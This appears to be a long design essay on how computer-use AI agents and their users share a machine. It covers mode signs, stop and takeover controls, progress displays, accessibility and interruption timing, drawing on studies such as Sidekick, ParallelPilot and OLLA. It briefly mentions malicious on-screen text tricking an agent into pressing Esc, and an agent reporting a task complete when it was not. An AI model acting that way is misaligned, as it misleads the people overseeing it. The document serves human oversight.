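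The experiments covered only two modes, both of which the person chose. Nobody will hold down a pedal for the 100 minutes of the invoice job either, so holding is better suited to brief actions. For example, a user could hold a key to keep the agent out of the form while correcting an amount, and releasing the key could leave the agent paused. The poor result for the latching pedal is also a reason to be wary of using a single button to both pause and resume the agent. A user who is mistaken about the current state will get the opposite of what they want. Separate Pause and Resume buttons avoid this problem because each button always has the same effect.

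### Listing the modes of an agent session

A designer can apply this evidence by listing every mode and, for each one, what the user's typing does and a sign that is clearly different from the others. Seven modes cover most sessions on a shared machine.

| Mode | What the agent is doing | Where the user's typing goes | A possible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing, and it is not reading the screen | The user's program | Grey icon, "Off" |
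| Watching | Reading the screen or choosing the next step | The user's program | Eye, "Reading Mail" |
| Acting in front | Using the front window and the keyboard focus | Possibly the agent's window | Border around the display, "Agent is using the keyboard" |
| Acting in the background | Working in another window | The user's program | Small pointer, "Working in Accounts" |
| Waiting for the person | Nothing until the user answers | The user's program, or the question once the user selects it | Question mark, "Save invoice 40?" |
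| Paused | Nothing until a stated condition is met | The user's program | Two bars, "Paused until you press Resume" |
| Person has taken over | Nothing until the user hands back | Any window, including the agent's | Hand, "You have control" |

The signs for waiting, paused and idle need to be easy to tell apart, because nothing moves on the screen in any of these states. A user who mistakes waiting for idle will think the job is finished, when the agent may have been waiting an hour for an answer about invoice 40. Idle needs its own sign because, if the screen showed none, the user could not tell a finished agent from one that had crashed.

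The next step is to list the changes between modes and everything that can cause them. With seven modes, there are 42 possible changes, and the designer should decide which ones the software permits.

| Change | Who or what can cause it | What to announce if the user did not cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle to watching | The user; a task sent from another device | Which task has started, and from where |
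| Watching to acting in the background, and back | The agent's software, with each batch | A change in the icon is enough |
| Watching or acting in the background to acting in front | The agent's software; the user, by granting a request | Which program needs the keyboard, before it takes it |
| Acting in front to watching or acting in the background | The agent's software | That the keyboard is the user's again |
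| Watching or acting to waiting | The agent's software; a permission prompt from the operating system | The question, and what will not happen until the user answers |
| Waiting to watching | The user, by answering | – |
| Watching, acting or waiting to paused | The user; software that detects typing; a lost connection | The cause, and what will end the pause |
| Paused to watching | The user; software, when typing stops or the connection returns | That work is resuming |
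| Any mode except idle to person has taken over | The user | – |
| Person has taken over to watching | The user, by handing back | – |
| Any other mode to idle | The user, by stopping the task; the agent's software, on finishing; a crash | Whether the task finished, and where it stopped if not |

In this scheme, an agent that has been waiting, paused or shut out always goes back to watching before it acts, because the user may have changed the form in the meantime. Unless the task ends, a takeover lasts until the user hands back control. A timer that handed it back automatically would change the mode without anyone commanding it.

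The agent can announce every change that the user did not cause without sending a stream of messages. If it reads and then acts once per invoice, it switches between watching and acting 400 times during the job. These switches do not affect where the user's typing goes, so the icon can alternate between the two states, or one sign can cover both. Switching to acting in front does redirect the user's typing, so it needs a more noticeable signal than a small icon.

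The signs may also have to vary with the program. Anthropic lets Claude only view browsers and trading platforms, click but not type in terminals and code editors, and fully control most other apps. A sign that reads "Working in Chrome" would overstate what Claude can do there.

### Existing designs against the list

Claude Code clearly tells users when it takes over the computer. The prompt for approving an app shows how many other apps will be hidden. When Claude starts using the computer, a notice reads "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop", and a second notice appears when Claude is done. But the first notice appears only once per turn. If the invoice job runs as a single turn, a user who comes back from lunch in the middle has missed it. They can tell from the hidden apps that something is unusual, but not which key stops Claude. The terminal stays visible throughout, so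 a permanent line there would solve this, as would a border around the display.

Anthropic's desktop app asks permission to use the full screen once per session. This avoids 200 identical questions, but it gives the user no warning of later takeovers. Suppose the accounting program accepts input only when its window is in front, and the user agrees at invoice 1. The agent can still surprise them when it takes the screen at invoice 87, more than 40 minutes later. The software can ask permission once and also give a short warning before each takeover.

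Claude also "generally waits" in the background while the user is typing. This reduces collisions, but it means the user can pause the agent without meaning to. Someone who types steadily could hold up the invoices all afternoon and conclude that the agent is slow or broken. A sign such as "Paused until you stop typing" would explain the delay and show that the agent will continue by itself, unlike a pause that lasts until the user presses Resume. Because "generally" allows for exceptions, users cannot rely on typing to keep the agent still.

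A mode can continue after the visible signs of it are gone, as happens with the lock that prevents two Claude Code sessions from controlling the machine at once. A session takes the lock with its first computer-use action and keeps it until the session exits. When the task is finished, the hidden apps return, the second notice appears, and the computer looks idle. If the user then starts another session and gives it a task on the screen, the task fails with an error that names the session holding the lock. Like Monk's sounds, the error comes only after the user has acted. A line reading "Finished, but still reserving the computer" would let the user know to close the old session first. Releasing the lock at the end of each task would remove the hidden mode, but another session could then take the machine between two related tasks.

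### Stopping, taking over and handing back

A stop key should work from any program, take effect immediately, and do nothing else. Claude Code's Esc key stops the agent immediately from any program. The software intercepts the key press so that malicious text on the screen cannot trick the agent into using Esc to dismiss a dialog.

If Esc stops the agent, a user who presses it just after the agent has finished may close a dialog in their own program and lose what they had typed there. In the foot-pedal study, experts often pressed Esc an extra time to make sure of the editor's mode, because the extra press normally did no harm. People will probably do the same with an agent, especially when they are alarmed, so a second press should be harmless. A key combination that no other program uses would prevent the problem, but it would be harder to remember than Esc. The software could instead keep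 intercepting Esc for a second or two after the agent stops.

Stopping also doesn't undo anything. If the agent has filled in an amount but not saved it, the form now contains a partly completed invoice. If it has pressed Save, the invoice is in the accounts. The sign shown after a stop should therefore include how far the agent got, such as "Stopped. Invoice 40 filled in, not saved."

Taking over is different from stopping because the task stays open while the user does part of it. OpenAI tells Codex users that they can stop the task or take over their computer at any time. When Codex is working on a locked Mac, any local keyboard or pointer input makes it lock the machine again. The software needs a rule for what counts as taking over. If every mouse movement counted, an agent working in the background would keep stopping while the user did other work. For a background agent, it makes more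 sense to count only clicks and keystrokes in the agent's own window, and for an agent working in the foreground, any deliberate input.

After a takeover, the software should discard any actions left over from the old batch before it resumes. Suppose the user takes over at invoice 40, corrects the amount, saves the invoice and opens the next blank form. If the agent continues the old batch, it will next press Save on an empty form. If it takes a new screenshot, the image will show the blank form but may not show that invoice 40 is already in the accounts, so the agent might enter it again. The handback control could ask the user to choose between "I saved this one" and "Continue with this one", which takes a second and prevents a duplicate payment.

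### When both type at once

Suppose the accounting program accepts typing only when it is in front. The writer types about 60 words a minute, or five characters a second. The agent's software brings the form to the front, enters 480.00 under Amount and puts the report back in front in 0.4 seconds. During that time, two of the writer's keystrokes go into the form. If they are letters, the field may reject them. If they are the last two digits of "2026", the amount may now read 480.0026. If one of them is Enter, the program may save the invoice before the agent has finished it.

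The writer sees a flicker and two missing characters in the report. This looks like an ordinary typing mistake, so the writer retypes the characters and carries on. If the writer typed without a break and this happened once per invoice, 400 characters would end up in the wrong place over the whole job.

The software can prevent most of this by waiting for a gap in the typing before it brings the form to the front. But writers stop to think and then start again, so a short warning also helps, such as "Accounts needs the keyboard in 3 seconds. Keep typing to postpone." Showing this warning 200 times would add ten minutes to the job and annoy the writer. The agent could instead read 20 invoices at a time in the background and enter each batch in one takeover, which would reduce the warnings to ten.

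Some keystrokes will still arrive at the wrong moment. Sellen and colleagues distinguished mode errors from synchronization errors, in which the person knew the mode but pressed a key less than 200 milliseconds before the pedal took effect. In their second experiment, people using the held pedal made 18 synchronization errors, just over one each. People cannot read a sign and stop their fingers in that time, so the software has to deal with these keystrokes. It could treat anything the user types within 200 milliseconds of a change as meant for the previous front window. The 200-millisecond figure comes from a text editor with a pedal, so it is a starting point for designers to test with agents.

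If the user is still typing after that, the user should have priority. The software knows which keystrokes it generated, so it can recognise the others as the user's. It should then take these steps:

1. Stop the agent's typing and cancel the rest of the batch, including any click on Save.
2. Return the keyboard to the report and deliver the user's characters there, in order.
3. Show the new state, for example "Paused until you stop typing. Invoice 87 not saved."
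4. When the pause ends, read the Amount field again and replace its whole content instead of continuing from the last digit.

If the software cannot hold back the user's characters, it should at least show which ones went into the form, so the user can check both documents.

Background input keeps the agent and the user from competing for the keyboard, but they can still interfere with each other in the same window. Suppose the user notices a wrong amount and starts correcting it while the agent is setting the same field through the accessibility interface. The agent's request replaces the entire value, so the correction is lost even though every keystroke went to the right place. To prevent this, the software should treat the user's first click or keystroke in the form as a takeover of that window. The agent can keep reading invoices in the mail program, but it leaves the form alone until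 the user returns control.

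## Signalling progress while the person works on something else

A mode sign helps only a user who looks at it, and someone writing a report may not look for half an hour. In that time the invoice agent can enter 60 invoices, but it may also stall or start making mistakes. An ambient signal has to convey the agent's progress and any problems without interrupting the user's writing.

### The edge of attention

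The best-known account of such signals comes from Weiser and Brown (1995) of Xerox PARC, who called their subject "calm technology". They define the periphery as "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver watching the road doesn't listen to the engine, but notices at once if it sounds wrong. The noise then moves to the centre of attention, and the driver can act on it. A calm technology moves easily between the periphery and the centre, and the person controls the movement. Weiser and Brown compare an office with a window onto the hallway to an open-plan desk. A colleague can glance through the window and walk on, but one who hovers beside an open desk more or less obliges the person sitting there to respond.

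Weiser and Brown's main example is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. She hung eight feet of plastic cord from a small motor in a ceiling and connected the motor to a network cable, so that passing data made the cord twitch. When the network was quiet, the cord twitched every few seconds, and when it was busy, the cord whirled loudly enough for people to hear it from their offices. Weiser and Brown thought this worked better than showing the traffic on a screen, because on-screen symbols "require interpretation and attention, and do not peripheralize well". Agents' signals are mostly symbols on a screen, so the same objection applies to them.

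Weiser and Brown offered examples, not measurements, and described their own ideas as incomplete. The engine example also doesn't carry over to agents. A fault directly changes the noise an engine makes, so nobody has to detect the fault first. But an agent that types a wrong amount produces the same pattern of activity as one that types the right amount, so a cord that twitched with each action would show only that the agent was busy.

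### What should move the progress bar

In the 1980s, many computers showed a static picture such as an hourglass while they worked. Myers (1985), in *Using Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces*, pointed out that such a picture doesn't show how fast a program is progressing or whether it has crashed. A progress bar that the program must update stops moving if the program crashes. Myers preferred graphics to numbers because graphics are quicker to read, take up little space, and don't suggest more precision than the estimate has. He was already considering background work, such as editing one file while the computer compiled another.

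In one experiment, 48 people each used two versions of a simple transport-management system. For half of them, only one version had progress indicators, and they rated that version clearly better (p = 0.0006). This shows that people like progress indicators, but the experiment didn't measure whether the indicators helped them notice a crash sooner.

Amer and Johnson found in *Information technology progress indicators* that people also prefer a bar that moves steadily to one that stalls before the end. An agent's bar is likely to stall, because one invoice with a missing tax number can take as long as ten ordinary ones. Moving the bar at a constant rate might well make users happier, but it would hide the best evidence that the agent was stuck.

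What a progress bar counts matters more than how it looks. If it counts actions, it keeps moving even when the agent clicks the same unresponsive button for ten minutes. Counting only invoices that the software has confirmed as saved avoids this, but the bar then moves by only half a percent every 30 seconds, so it looks still most of the time even when the agent is working. Adding the time since the last success, as in "87 of 200, last saved 20 seconds ago", lets the user tell a slow agent from a stuck one. A separate program should update that time, because if the agent's own software does it and crashes, the display may stay at "20 seconds ago".

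For some jobs, such as tidying an inbox, nobody can say in advance how many steps are needed, so a percentage would be a guess. A count like "87 messages filed" is less misleading, although it doesn't help the user plan the rest of the day.

### How much a display should change

*Tradeoffs in Displaying Peripheral Information* (Maglio and Campbell, 2000) describes peripheral information as information that isn't central to a person's current task but may help them do it better or keep track of less important tasks. In one experiment, people edited documents while news headlines scrolled continuously, scrolled with pauses, or faded in at the edge of the screen. When asked about the headlines later, people remembered about as much in each case, but all the animated versions had distracted them from editing. In other experiments, people who were browsing for information worked just as fast with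 animated text beside them, so the distraction seems to depend on the main task. Writing a report is more like editing than browsing, so a running ticker of the agent's actions would be a poor choice for someone writing one.

The display should change very little while the work is going normally and change clearly when the user ought to look. A display that never changes is useless, but if it changes with each of the agent's 1,000 actions, the user will either be unable to ignore it or learn to ignore it and miss the one change that matters. The software therefore has to distinguish normal work from situations that need the user's attention, which is much harder than drawing the display and raises questions about alert thresholds and false alarms.

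*Clipping Lists and Change Borders* (Matthews, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) compared two ways of reducing a background window to a small display: extracting its most relevant content, and signalling only that something has changed. The accounting form changes with every field the agent fills in, so a change signal would be on almost permanently. An extract such as "Invoice 87, amount 480.00" is more informative, but the writer has to read it. A change signal is better suited to a window that rarely changes, such as the one in which the agent asks questions.

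People can tolerate a peripheral display for a long time if it is discreet enough. *Sideshow* (2001) describes a display that Microsoft built to keep people aware of colleagues and information. Several hundred employees used it in a seven-month trial, and the data indicated that it kept them informed without distracting them too much. However, an agent's mistake is harder to notice than a colleague coming online, and missing it matters more.

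### Arithmetic beside a faulty agent

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the report writer's situation. They first surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools and interviewed three people with experience of computer-use agents. Many did other work while the AI was busy and occasionally switched windows to check on it. An agent in the background could get stuck or finish long before anyone looked.

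Sidekick adds progress signals to an existing agent. Its small window stays above all the others and shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour based on the number of consecutive failures. A model that can read images compares screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether the result matches the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. The window starts green and turns yellow after more than three consecutive failures, orange after more than six and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick also pauses the agent. The team chose these thresholds based on the errors it saw while building the prototype.

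When the user turns to the agent, Sidekick summarises and replays what the agent has done. While the user watches, it speaks the agent's reasoning aloud, marks clicks on the screen and plays sounds for clicking and typing.

Thirty people (average age 22.6) played a teaching assistant with two jobs. The main job was two-digit arithmetic, and the other was copying scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet with three columns of 16 entries. The agent filled in the columns and, as the researchers had instructed, put two random errors in each.

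A correct sum earned one point and a wrong one lost one. A correct spreadsheet entry earned three points and a wrong one lost 12, so correcting a wrong entry was worth 15 points, as much as 15 correct sums. Blanks scored zero in both jobs. In pilot studies, people overlooked errors when the penalties were smaller and avoided using the agent when they were larger.

Everyone worked for eight sessions of eight minutes. In the first and last they did both jobs alone. In the other six they had the agent's help, twice under each of three conditions, in varying order:

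- **Chat:** the agent's text messages, in a window behind the arithmetic.
- **Peripheral text:** the same chat, plus a small display with short summaries, whose colour never changed.
- **Sidekick:** the same chat, plus all of Sidekick's features.

| Average per session | Chat | Peripheral text | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 148 | 139 | 163 |
| Spreadsheet score | 79 | 69 | 98 |
| Arithmetic (total minus spreadsheet) | 69 | 70 | 64 |
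| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches to the agent | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds of monitoring per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

People working alone averaged 115 points. They did significantly better with the chat and with Sidekick, but not with peripheral text (p = .075). Sidekick also beat peripheral text on total score (p = .001), but its lead over the chat was only marginally significant (p = .079).

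Its clear advantage was in the spreadsheet, where people left about half as many errors as with the chat. The 1.2 extra corrections were worth 18 points, nearly all of the 19.5-point difference in spreadsheet scores.

Arithmetic scores did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = .222). Subtracting the spreadsheet score from the total leaves about five points fewer with Sidekick than with the chat, which is why the total improved by less than the spreadsheet score did. This difference may be chance, but 30 participants are too few to rule out a small drop in performance on the main task. One participant complained that too many things were going on and wanted a simple colour cue on demand.

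People switched to the agent about every 40 seconds in all three conditions, so Sidekick didn't make them check it more often. They had good reason to check, since the agent made errors in every column and they lost 12 points for each one. At that rate, the report writer would look at the invoices 150 times in 100 minutes. The results therefore apply more to people who already check constantly than to someone who has half forgotten the agent is there.

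### Why an unchanging colour reassured people

Peripheral text showed more information than the chat did, but people scored no better with it. One participant said the text "made it seem everything was fine". Another found it impossible to calculate and see the text at the same time.

These two remarks are consistent, because people can take in a colour while they are doing sums but have to stop to read a sentence. They therefore noticed only the display's colour, which never changed, and took it as a sign that all was well. The centred guidance bars had the same effect on the flight to Strasbourg. The chat window didn't reassure people in this way, because it was behind the browser and they had to go and look at it.

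Given the points for correct and wrong entries, the average scores imply about 36 correct entries out of 48 with the chat, 38 with Sidekick and 32 with peripheral text. Peripheral text left no more errors than the chat, so its lower score probably came from blank cells, as would happen if the agent got stuck and nobody noticed. This is a rough inference, because Chang and colleagues don't report the breakdown.

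A designer who wants a permanent text display should give it a neutral colour, such as grey, and use green only for something the software has checked.

### What Sidekick's colours can detect

By that standard, Sidekick's own green is too reassuring. The researchers planted two errors per column, and two wrong entries are unlikely to produce four failed actions in a row. A wrong entry may not even count as a failure. If the right score is 65 but the agent sets out to type 56 and does so, the action may match its subgoal.

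The rule is better at detecting an agent that is stuck than one that repeats a mistake between successful actions. The invoice agent takes six seconds per action, so the window would turn yellow after 24 seconds of consecutive failures. After 54 seconds, it would turn red and the agent would stop. But if the agent entered every amount under Tax and did everything else correctly, four successful actions would follow each failure and reset the count. The window would stay green through 200 wrong invoices, even if the checking model flagged the mistake every time.

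Counting failures per invoice would fix that case, but checking the finished work would catch more. For example, after every 20 invoices, the software could compare the total entered in the accounts with the total of the invoices, and turn the display yellow if they differed. This would also catch amounts the agent misread, as long as the software reads the invoices independently of the agent.

The study tested Sidekick's features together, so it cannot show which of them led people to correct more errors. Twenty-one of the 30 participants said that the colours showed them the agent's state and helped them step in. Nineteen mentioned the summaries, 13 the marks that showed where the agent had worked most recently, and 12 the thumbnail. The marks and the replay could lead people straight to a wrong cell, which the colours could not. The automatic pause may also have helped. A simple way to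 measure the colour's contribution would be to add only the changing colour to the peripheral text.

The study also used one task, in short sessions with frequent errors, so it doesn't show whether people would still react to a yellow window after three weeks without errors.

### Watching several agents

Many software developers run several coding agents at once, so they have more practice than most people at monitoring AI agents. These agents work mainly with files and text commands, but developers have the same difficulty as the report writer, with several agents to follow instead of one. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 such developers at Microsoft, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at a time.

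Ten of the 14 arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, and two of these relied on the small spinner in each terminal tab. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. They most often missed questions and errors, which halt the agent. A spinner is a weak signal for these because the user has to notice that something at the edge of vision has stopped moving, and it also stops when the agent finishes.

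Long and colleagues built a dashboard with a card for each task. The card is blue while the agent is working and shows a one-line summary. If the agent asks a question, hits an error or is inactive for too long, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows the reason. When the agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and shows a message asking the developer to check the result. A button on the card opens the agent's own terminal. Because cards don't blink while work is going normally, the strongest signal appears only when someone is needed.

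Sixteen developers then worked on two sets of six coding tasks for up to 20 minutes each, one set with ParallelPilot and one without. They completed 5.69 tasks on average with it and 4.19 without. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them at 6.19 with ParallelPilot and 3.63 without, and the effort of keeping track at 2.75 with it and 4.63 without.

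Developers' sense of control did not change significantly (3.94 without ParallelPilot, 4.31 with it), and neither did their belief that their interventions had corrected the agent. A blinking card directs people to the right window, but they still have to work out what the agent has done. Some developers found this harder with the dashboard. Without it, they had refreshed their memory of each session whenever they switched windows, and one described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation".

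The extra tasks are weak evidence that the dashboard itself helped, because ParallelPilot also planned the work and kept agents from editing the same files. In an exploratory analysis, the developers whose planning ratings improved most also tended to complete more additional tasks. Those whose monitoring ratings improved most felt more efficient but showed no significant gain in completed tasks. The researchers also asked people how well they noticed events instead of timing their responses.

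In Sidekick, green means that the work is going well, but in ParallelPilot it means that the agent has finished and is waiting for a review. Someone used to Sidekick could leave a finished ParallelPilot agent idle, thinking it was still working. A word or symbol next to the colour would prevent this.

If three agents share the invoices, a single overall signal should show the state of the agent with the most serious problem. An average would hide that problem, because the two working agents can keep the total rising while the third repeats the same failed click.

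### Sound, speech and touch

Sound reaches a user who is looking elsewhere, as the engine and the Dangling String show. In the Sidekick study, one participant who had returned to the arithmetic liked being able to hear that the agent was working properly. Some found the colour changes distracting and suggested brief sounds instead. Others thought speech was unnecessary when they could already see what the agent was doing. Chang and colleagues did not test sound separately, so these are only participants' opinions.

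Speech can give a reason, such as "Invoice 40 has no tax number", but hearing words makes it harder to write. A short tone interferes less, but people can remember the meanings of only a few tones. Everyone in the room can hear either sound, and speech may disclose a supplier's name during a video call. Silence can mean that the work is going well, that the agent has crashed or that the user has turned the volume down, so the screen should always show the current state as well.

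A vibrating phone or watch is private and reaches a user who has left the desk. It conveys little beyond "look now", and it competes with every other app that makes the phone vibrate. Neither Sidekick nor ParallelPilot used vibration, so designers will need to test it themselves.

For the invoice job, a sensible division might look like this:

| Event | On the screen | By ear | By touch |
|---|---|---|---|
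| The agent saves an invoice | The count rises by one | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent saves nothing for two minutes | The bar changes colour and shape: "Stalled at invoice 87" | One short tone | Nothing |
| The agent has a question | "Invoice 87 needs an answer" | A different tone; the question aloud on request | A buzz, if the user is away |
| The agent stops on an error | "Stopped. 86 saved" | The same tone as for a stall, repeated once | A buzz, if the user is away |
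| The agent finishes | "200 of 200 saved" | A closing tone | A buzz, if the user has asked for one |

The two minutes correspond to four ordinary invoices, and would be far too short for an agent that was installing software.

### Users who are blind, colour-blind or deaf

Purely visual signals don't help a blind person, whose screen reader speaks the contents of the screen or sends them to a braille display. An agent working in the foreground may move the keyboard focus, and since screen readers follow the focus, the user hears the accounting form the agent is working on instead of their own report. If the agent works in the background, the focus stays where it is and the user hears nothing about the agent's progress.

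In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied how blind people use computer-use agents. Existing agents depended so heavily on sight that the researchers first had to build an accessible layer, OLLA. Eight blind people used it on their own Windows computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 programs. OLLA gave audio feedback after every action and again when the agent decided the task was complete. The researchers did not compare this feedback with any other kind.

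Audio after every action suits short commands such as inserting a table, but it would not suit the invoices. If each announcement took two seconds, 1,000 of them would fill 33 of the 100 minutes and compete with the screen reader, which the user needs for writing the report. One spoken line after every 20 invoices would make ten announcements. Between them, the user could press a key to hear the current state, as a sighted person might glance at the screen. Participants asked for something similar when they were stuck in the middle of a task. They wanted to hear where they were, what their options were and what to do next.

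WAI-ARIA, the accessibility standard for web applications, lets a program mark an update as "polite", so that the screen reader waits for a pause, or "assertive", so that it speaks at once. Progress reports should be marked polite, and a designer might reserve assertive updates for the moment before the agent takes control of the keyboard.

A completion sound is risky for someone who cannot check the result at a glance. OLLA relied on the model's own report that a task was complete. It ran on GPT-5, an older model, which fully completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34%. Newer agents do better, but one of OLLA's failures shows the risk. When asked to save a document as a PDF, the agent opened the right dialog and chose PDF but never pressed Save. If an agent reports success at that point, the user hears the completion sound but has no file. The software should play the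 sound only after it has found the result, such as the saved file.

Blind users may also encounter more errors. According to Kodandaram and colleagues, *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) shows that agents perform worse under assistive technology conditions. Participants in the OLLA study wanted the agent to explain what it was about to do and to ask before clicking anything important. One said, "I do not want it making decisions on its own."

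Colour-blind users may not be able to tell the colours of Sidekick's window apart. Roughly one man in 12 of northern European descent has trouble distinguishing reds and greens, and Sidekick's scale runs from green through yellow and orange to red. Chang and colleagues report no results for colour-blind participants. Colour-blind users can still use the window's text and thumbnail, but these need the kind of attention that made peripheral text a poor signal. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines rule out colour as the only visual means of conveying information. The window could also change shape, for example from a thin strip to a thick one, or grow darker at each stage. This would help people with full colour vision too, because shape and brightness are easier to make out than hue at the edge of vision.

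Deaf users can't hear a tone, and they may already be watching something else. Cavender, Bigham and Ladner studied deaf and hard-of-hearing students who had to divide their attention between a teacher, an interpreter or captions, slides and their own notes. Their software showed a visual notification when a slide changed or a new person began to speak. Students who liked the notifications were more likely to use them to improve their performance. A deaf report writer following captions in a meeting has a similar problem, and could easily miss a signal in the corner of another monitor. It would be better to let the user choose where the signal appears, such as beside the captions, and to offer vibration for the few events that cannot wait.

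## Choosing when to interrupt

Users can ignore an ambient signal, which is an advantage for most events, but a few events justify interrupting the user's work. The designer can choose from five responses, each requiring more of the user's attention than the one before.

| Response | What the agent does meanwhile | Example from the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet | Carries on | The agent mistypes an amount and corrects it before saving |
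| Signal at the edge of attention | Carries on | The count rises from 86 to 87 |
| Notify | Carries on | "Five invoices have no tax number" |
| Ask for approval | Holds back one action and does other work | "Invoice 87 looks like a copy of invoice 52. Save it?" |
| Stop until the person answers | Nothing | "These are last year's accounts. Continue?" |

If the writer is at lunch for an hour, an agent that sets invoice 87 aside can enter about 120 others, while one that stops enters none. But if the doubt concerns every invoice, such as which year's accounts to use, an agent that carries on with a wrong guess would repeat the mistake about 120 times.

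### Weighing the interruption against the loss

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out when software should alert people to new email. In simplified form, their rule is to interrupt if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that something needs attention, L is the extra loss if the person finds out later instead of now, and C is the cost of the interruption. L depends on how fast the loss grows and on how long it would be before the person looked anyway. C depends on what the person is doing, which the software has to estimate from evidence such as their calendar, their typing and the program in front.

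Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent is putting every amount in the wrong field, and the writer would not otherwise look for 30 minutes. If the agent is wrong, there would be 60 wrong entries by then, each taking a minute to fix, so L is 60 minutes and p × L is six minutes. If an interruption takes up two minutes of the writer's time, the agent should interrupt. But if only one amount is wrong and the writer can fix it just as easily at the end of the job, L is close to zero, and the agent can wait even if it is certain of the error. An alert also helps little if the writer already checks every 40 seconds, as people did in the Sidekick study.

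Horvitz and colleagues extend the rule to grouped alerts. Grouping combines the value of several messages and interrupts the person only once, though with a longer message. So if five invoices lack a tax number, one question about all five is better than five separate questions.

Besides acting or doing nothing, an agent can ask the user. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that estimated from an email's text how likely the reader was to want a calendar entry. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, asked the reader if it was between that threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was above both.

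The same reasoning applies when the agent is unsure whether an invoice is correct. Suppose the user loses 20 minutes if the agent saves an incorrect invoice, five if it skips a correct one, and one if it asks a question, which always gets the right answer. The agent should then save the invoice if it is more than 95% likely to be correct, skip it below 20%, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating and loses two minutes to a question, the agent should ask only between 40% and 90%.

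These values are guesses, and LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves. The calculation also relies on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, which may be 99% even when the agent has mistaken the Tax field for the Amount field. A high estimate therefore shouldn't be the only reason for not interrupting.

### Waiting for a better moment

The same interruption disrupts people less at some moments than at others. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. In each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 59 characters jumped and 80 small matching tasks interrupted the game. Each task covered the game, which kept running underneath. After an hour of practice, everyone tried four ways of timing the interruptions.

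| Method | When the matching task appeared | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Quickest responses | Most switching and least accurate matching |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announced it, and the person chose when to open it | Most characters saved | Slow responses, and more matches left undone |
| Mediated | When few characters were in the air, or too many matches were waiting | Efficient play, with few matches left undone | Hard to predict |
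| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Least switching | Fewest characters saved |

McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small delays are critical, in which case immediate interruption is better. The invoice agent would therefore show "Invoice 87 needs an answer" and let the writer open the question when ready. A badly timed interruption may do less damage to report writing than to the game, because a report doesn't change while its author looks away.

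Seventeen of the 36 people preferred negotiation, but five ranked it last. On several measures, including success in the game, people tended to do best with the method they liked most, which is a good reason to make the timing of interruptions a setting.

Software can also look for good moments itself. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) describes an experiment in which 12 people planned routes, edited documents and sorted email. An experimenter interrupted them with a news article and asked them to choose a title for it. The researchers had already measured mental workload during such tasks from the size of people's pupils, and they used those measurements to pick the best and worst moments to interrupt. In document editing, the best moment was after the last edit and before saving, and the worst was when the person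 had placed the pointer and was about to type.

When interrupted at the best moments, people took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume work, compared with 6.69 seconds at the worst moments and 5.66 seconds at random ones. They also rated the well-timed interruptions as less annoying, but those differences fell just short of statistical significance. The best moments were usually within a few seconds of the worst ones.

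The saving of four or five seconds covers only the time to the first useful keystroke or click. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites other research reporting that people can take 10 to 25 minutes to get back to an interrupted activity in everyday work, and that interrupted tasks can take up to 27% longer and contain up to twice as many errors.

The Oasis system detects breakpoints, the boundaries between units of activity, and holds notifications until one arrives. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when switching from editing code to running it, a medium one when moving to another file in the same project, and a coarse one when switching to a media player. Interruptions at coarser breakpoints are less disruptive, but these breakpoints come less often. Oasis can detect coarse breakpoints in any program but needs an add-on for each program to detect finer ones. An agent that already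 reads the screen might recognise the end of a paragraph without an add-on, but it would have to watch the user's report as well as the invoices, which many users would not want.

Delaying a question can also cause harm. If the agent may be making the same mistake on every invoice, waiting three minutes for the user to finish a paragraph could add six wrong entries. Unlike an email program, an agent can keep the harm from growing while it waits, by pausing the doubtful work at once. It can then ask at the next breakpoint, or after a few minutes if none comes.

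### Why most alerts can be false

The software has to detect that something is wrong before it can decide when to show an alert. Suppose 2% of the agent's 200 entries are wrong, and a checking program catches 90% of the wrong entries but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Entries | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4 | 3.6 |
| Correct | 196 | 9.8 |
| Total | 200 | 13.4 |

The writer would get an alert every seven and a half minutes, and only 3.6 of the 13.4 alerts, or about 27%, would be real. The checker is fairly accurate, but correct entries are so much more common than incorrect ones that even a small rate of false alarms produces most of the alerts.

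As the agent improves, a smaller share of the checker's alerts are real. If the agent gets only one invoice in 200 wrong, the same checker raises an average of 0.9 true alerts and almost ten false ones per 200 invoices, so about 8% are real. A useful checker may therefore become a nuisance when the agent moves to a better model.

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it is silent. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), false alarms reduce compliance, an effect known as "cry wolf", while missed events reduce reliance. People who hear too many false alarms respond late or not at all, and people whose alarm has missed something go back to checking for themselves.

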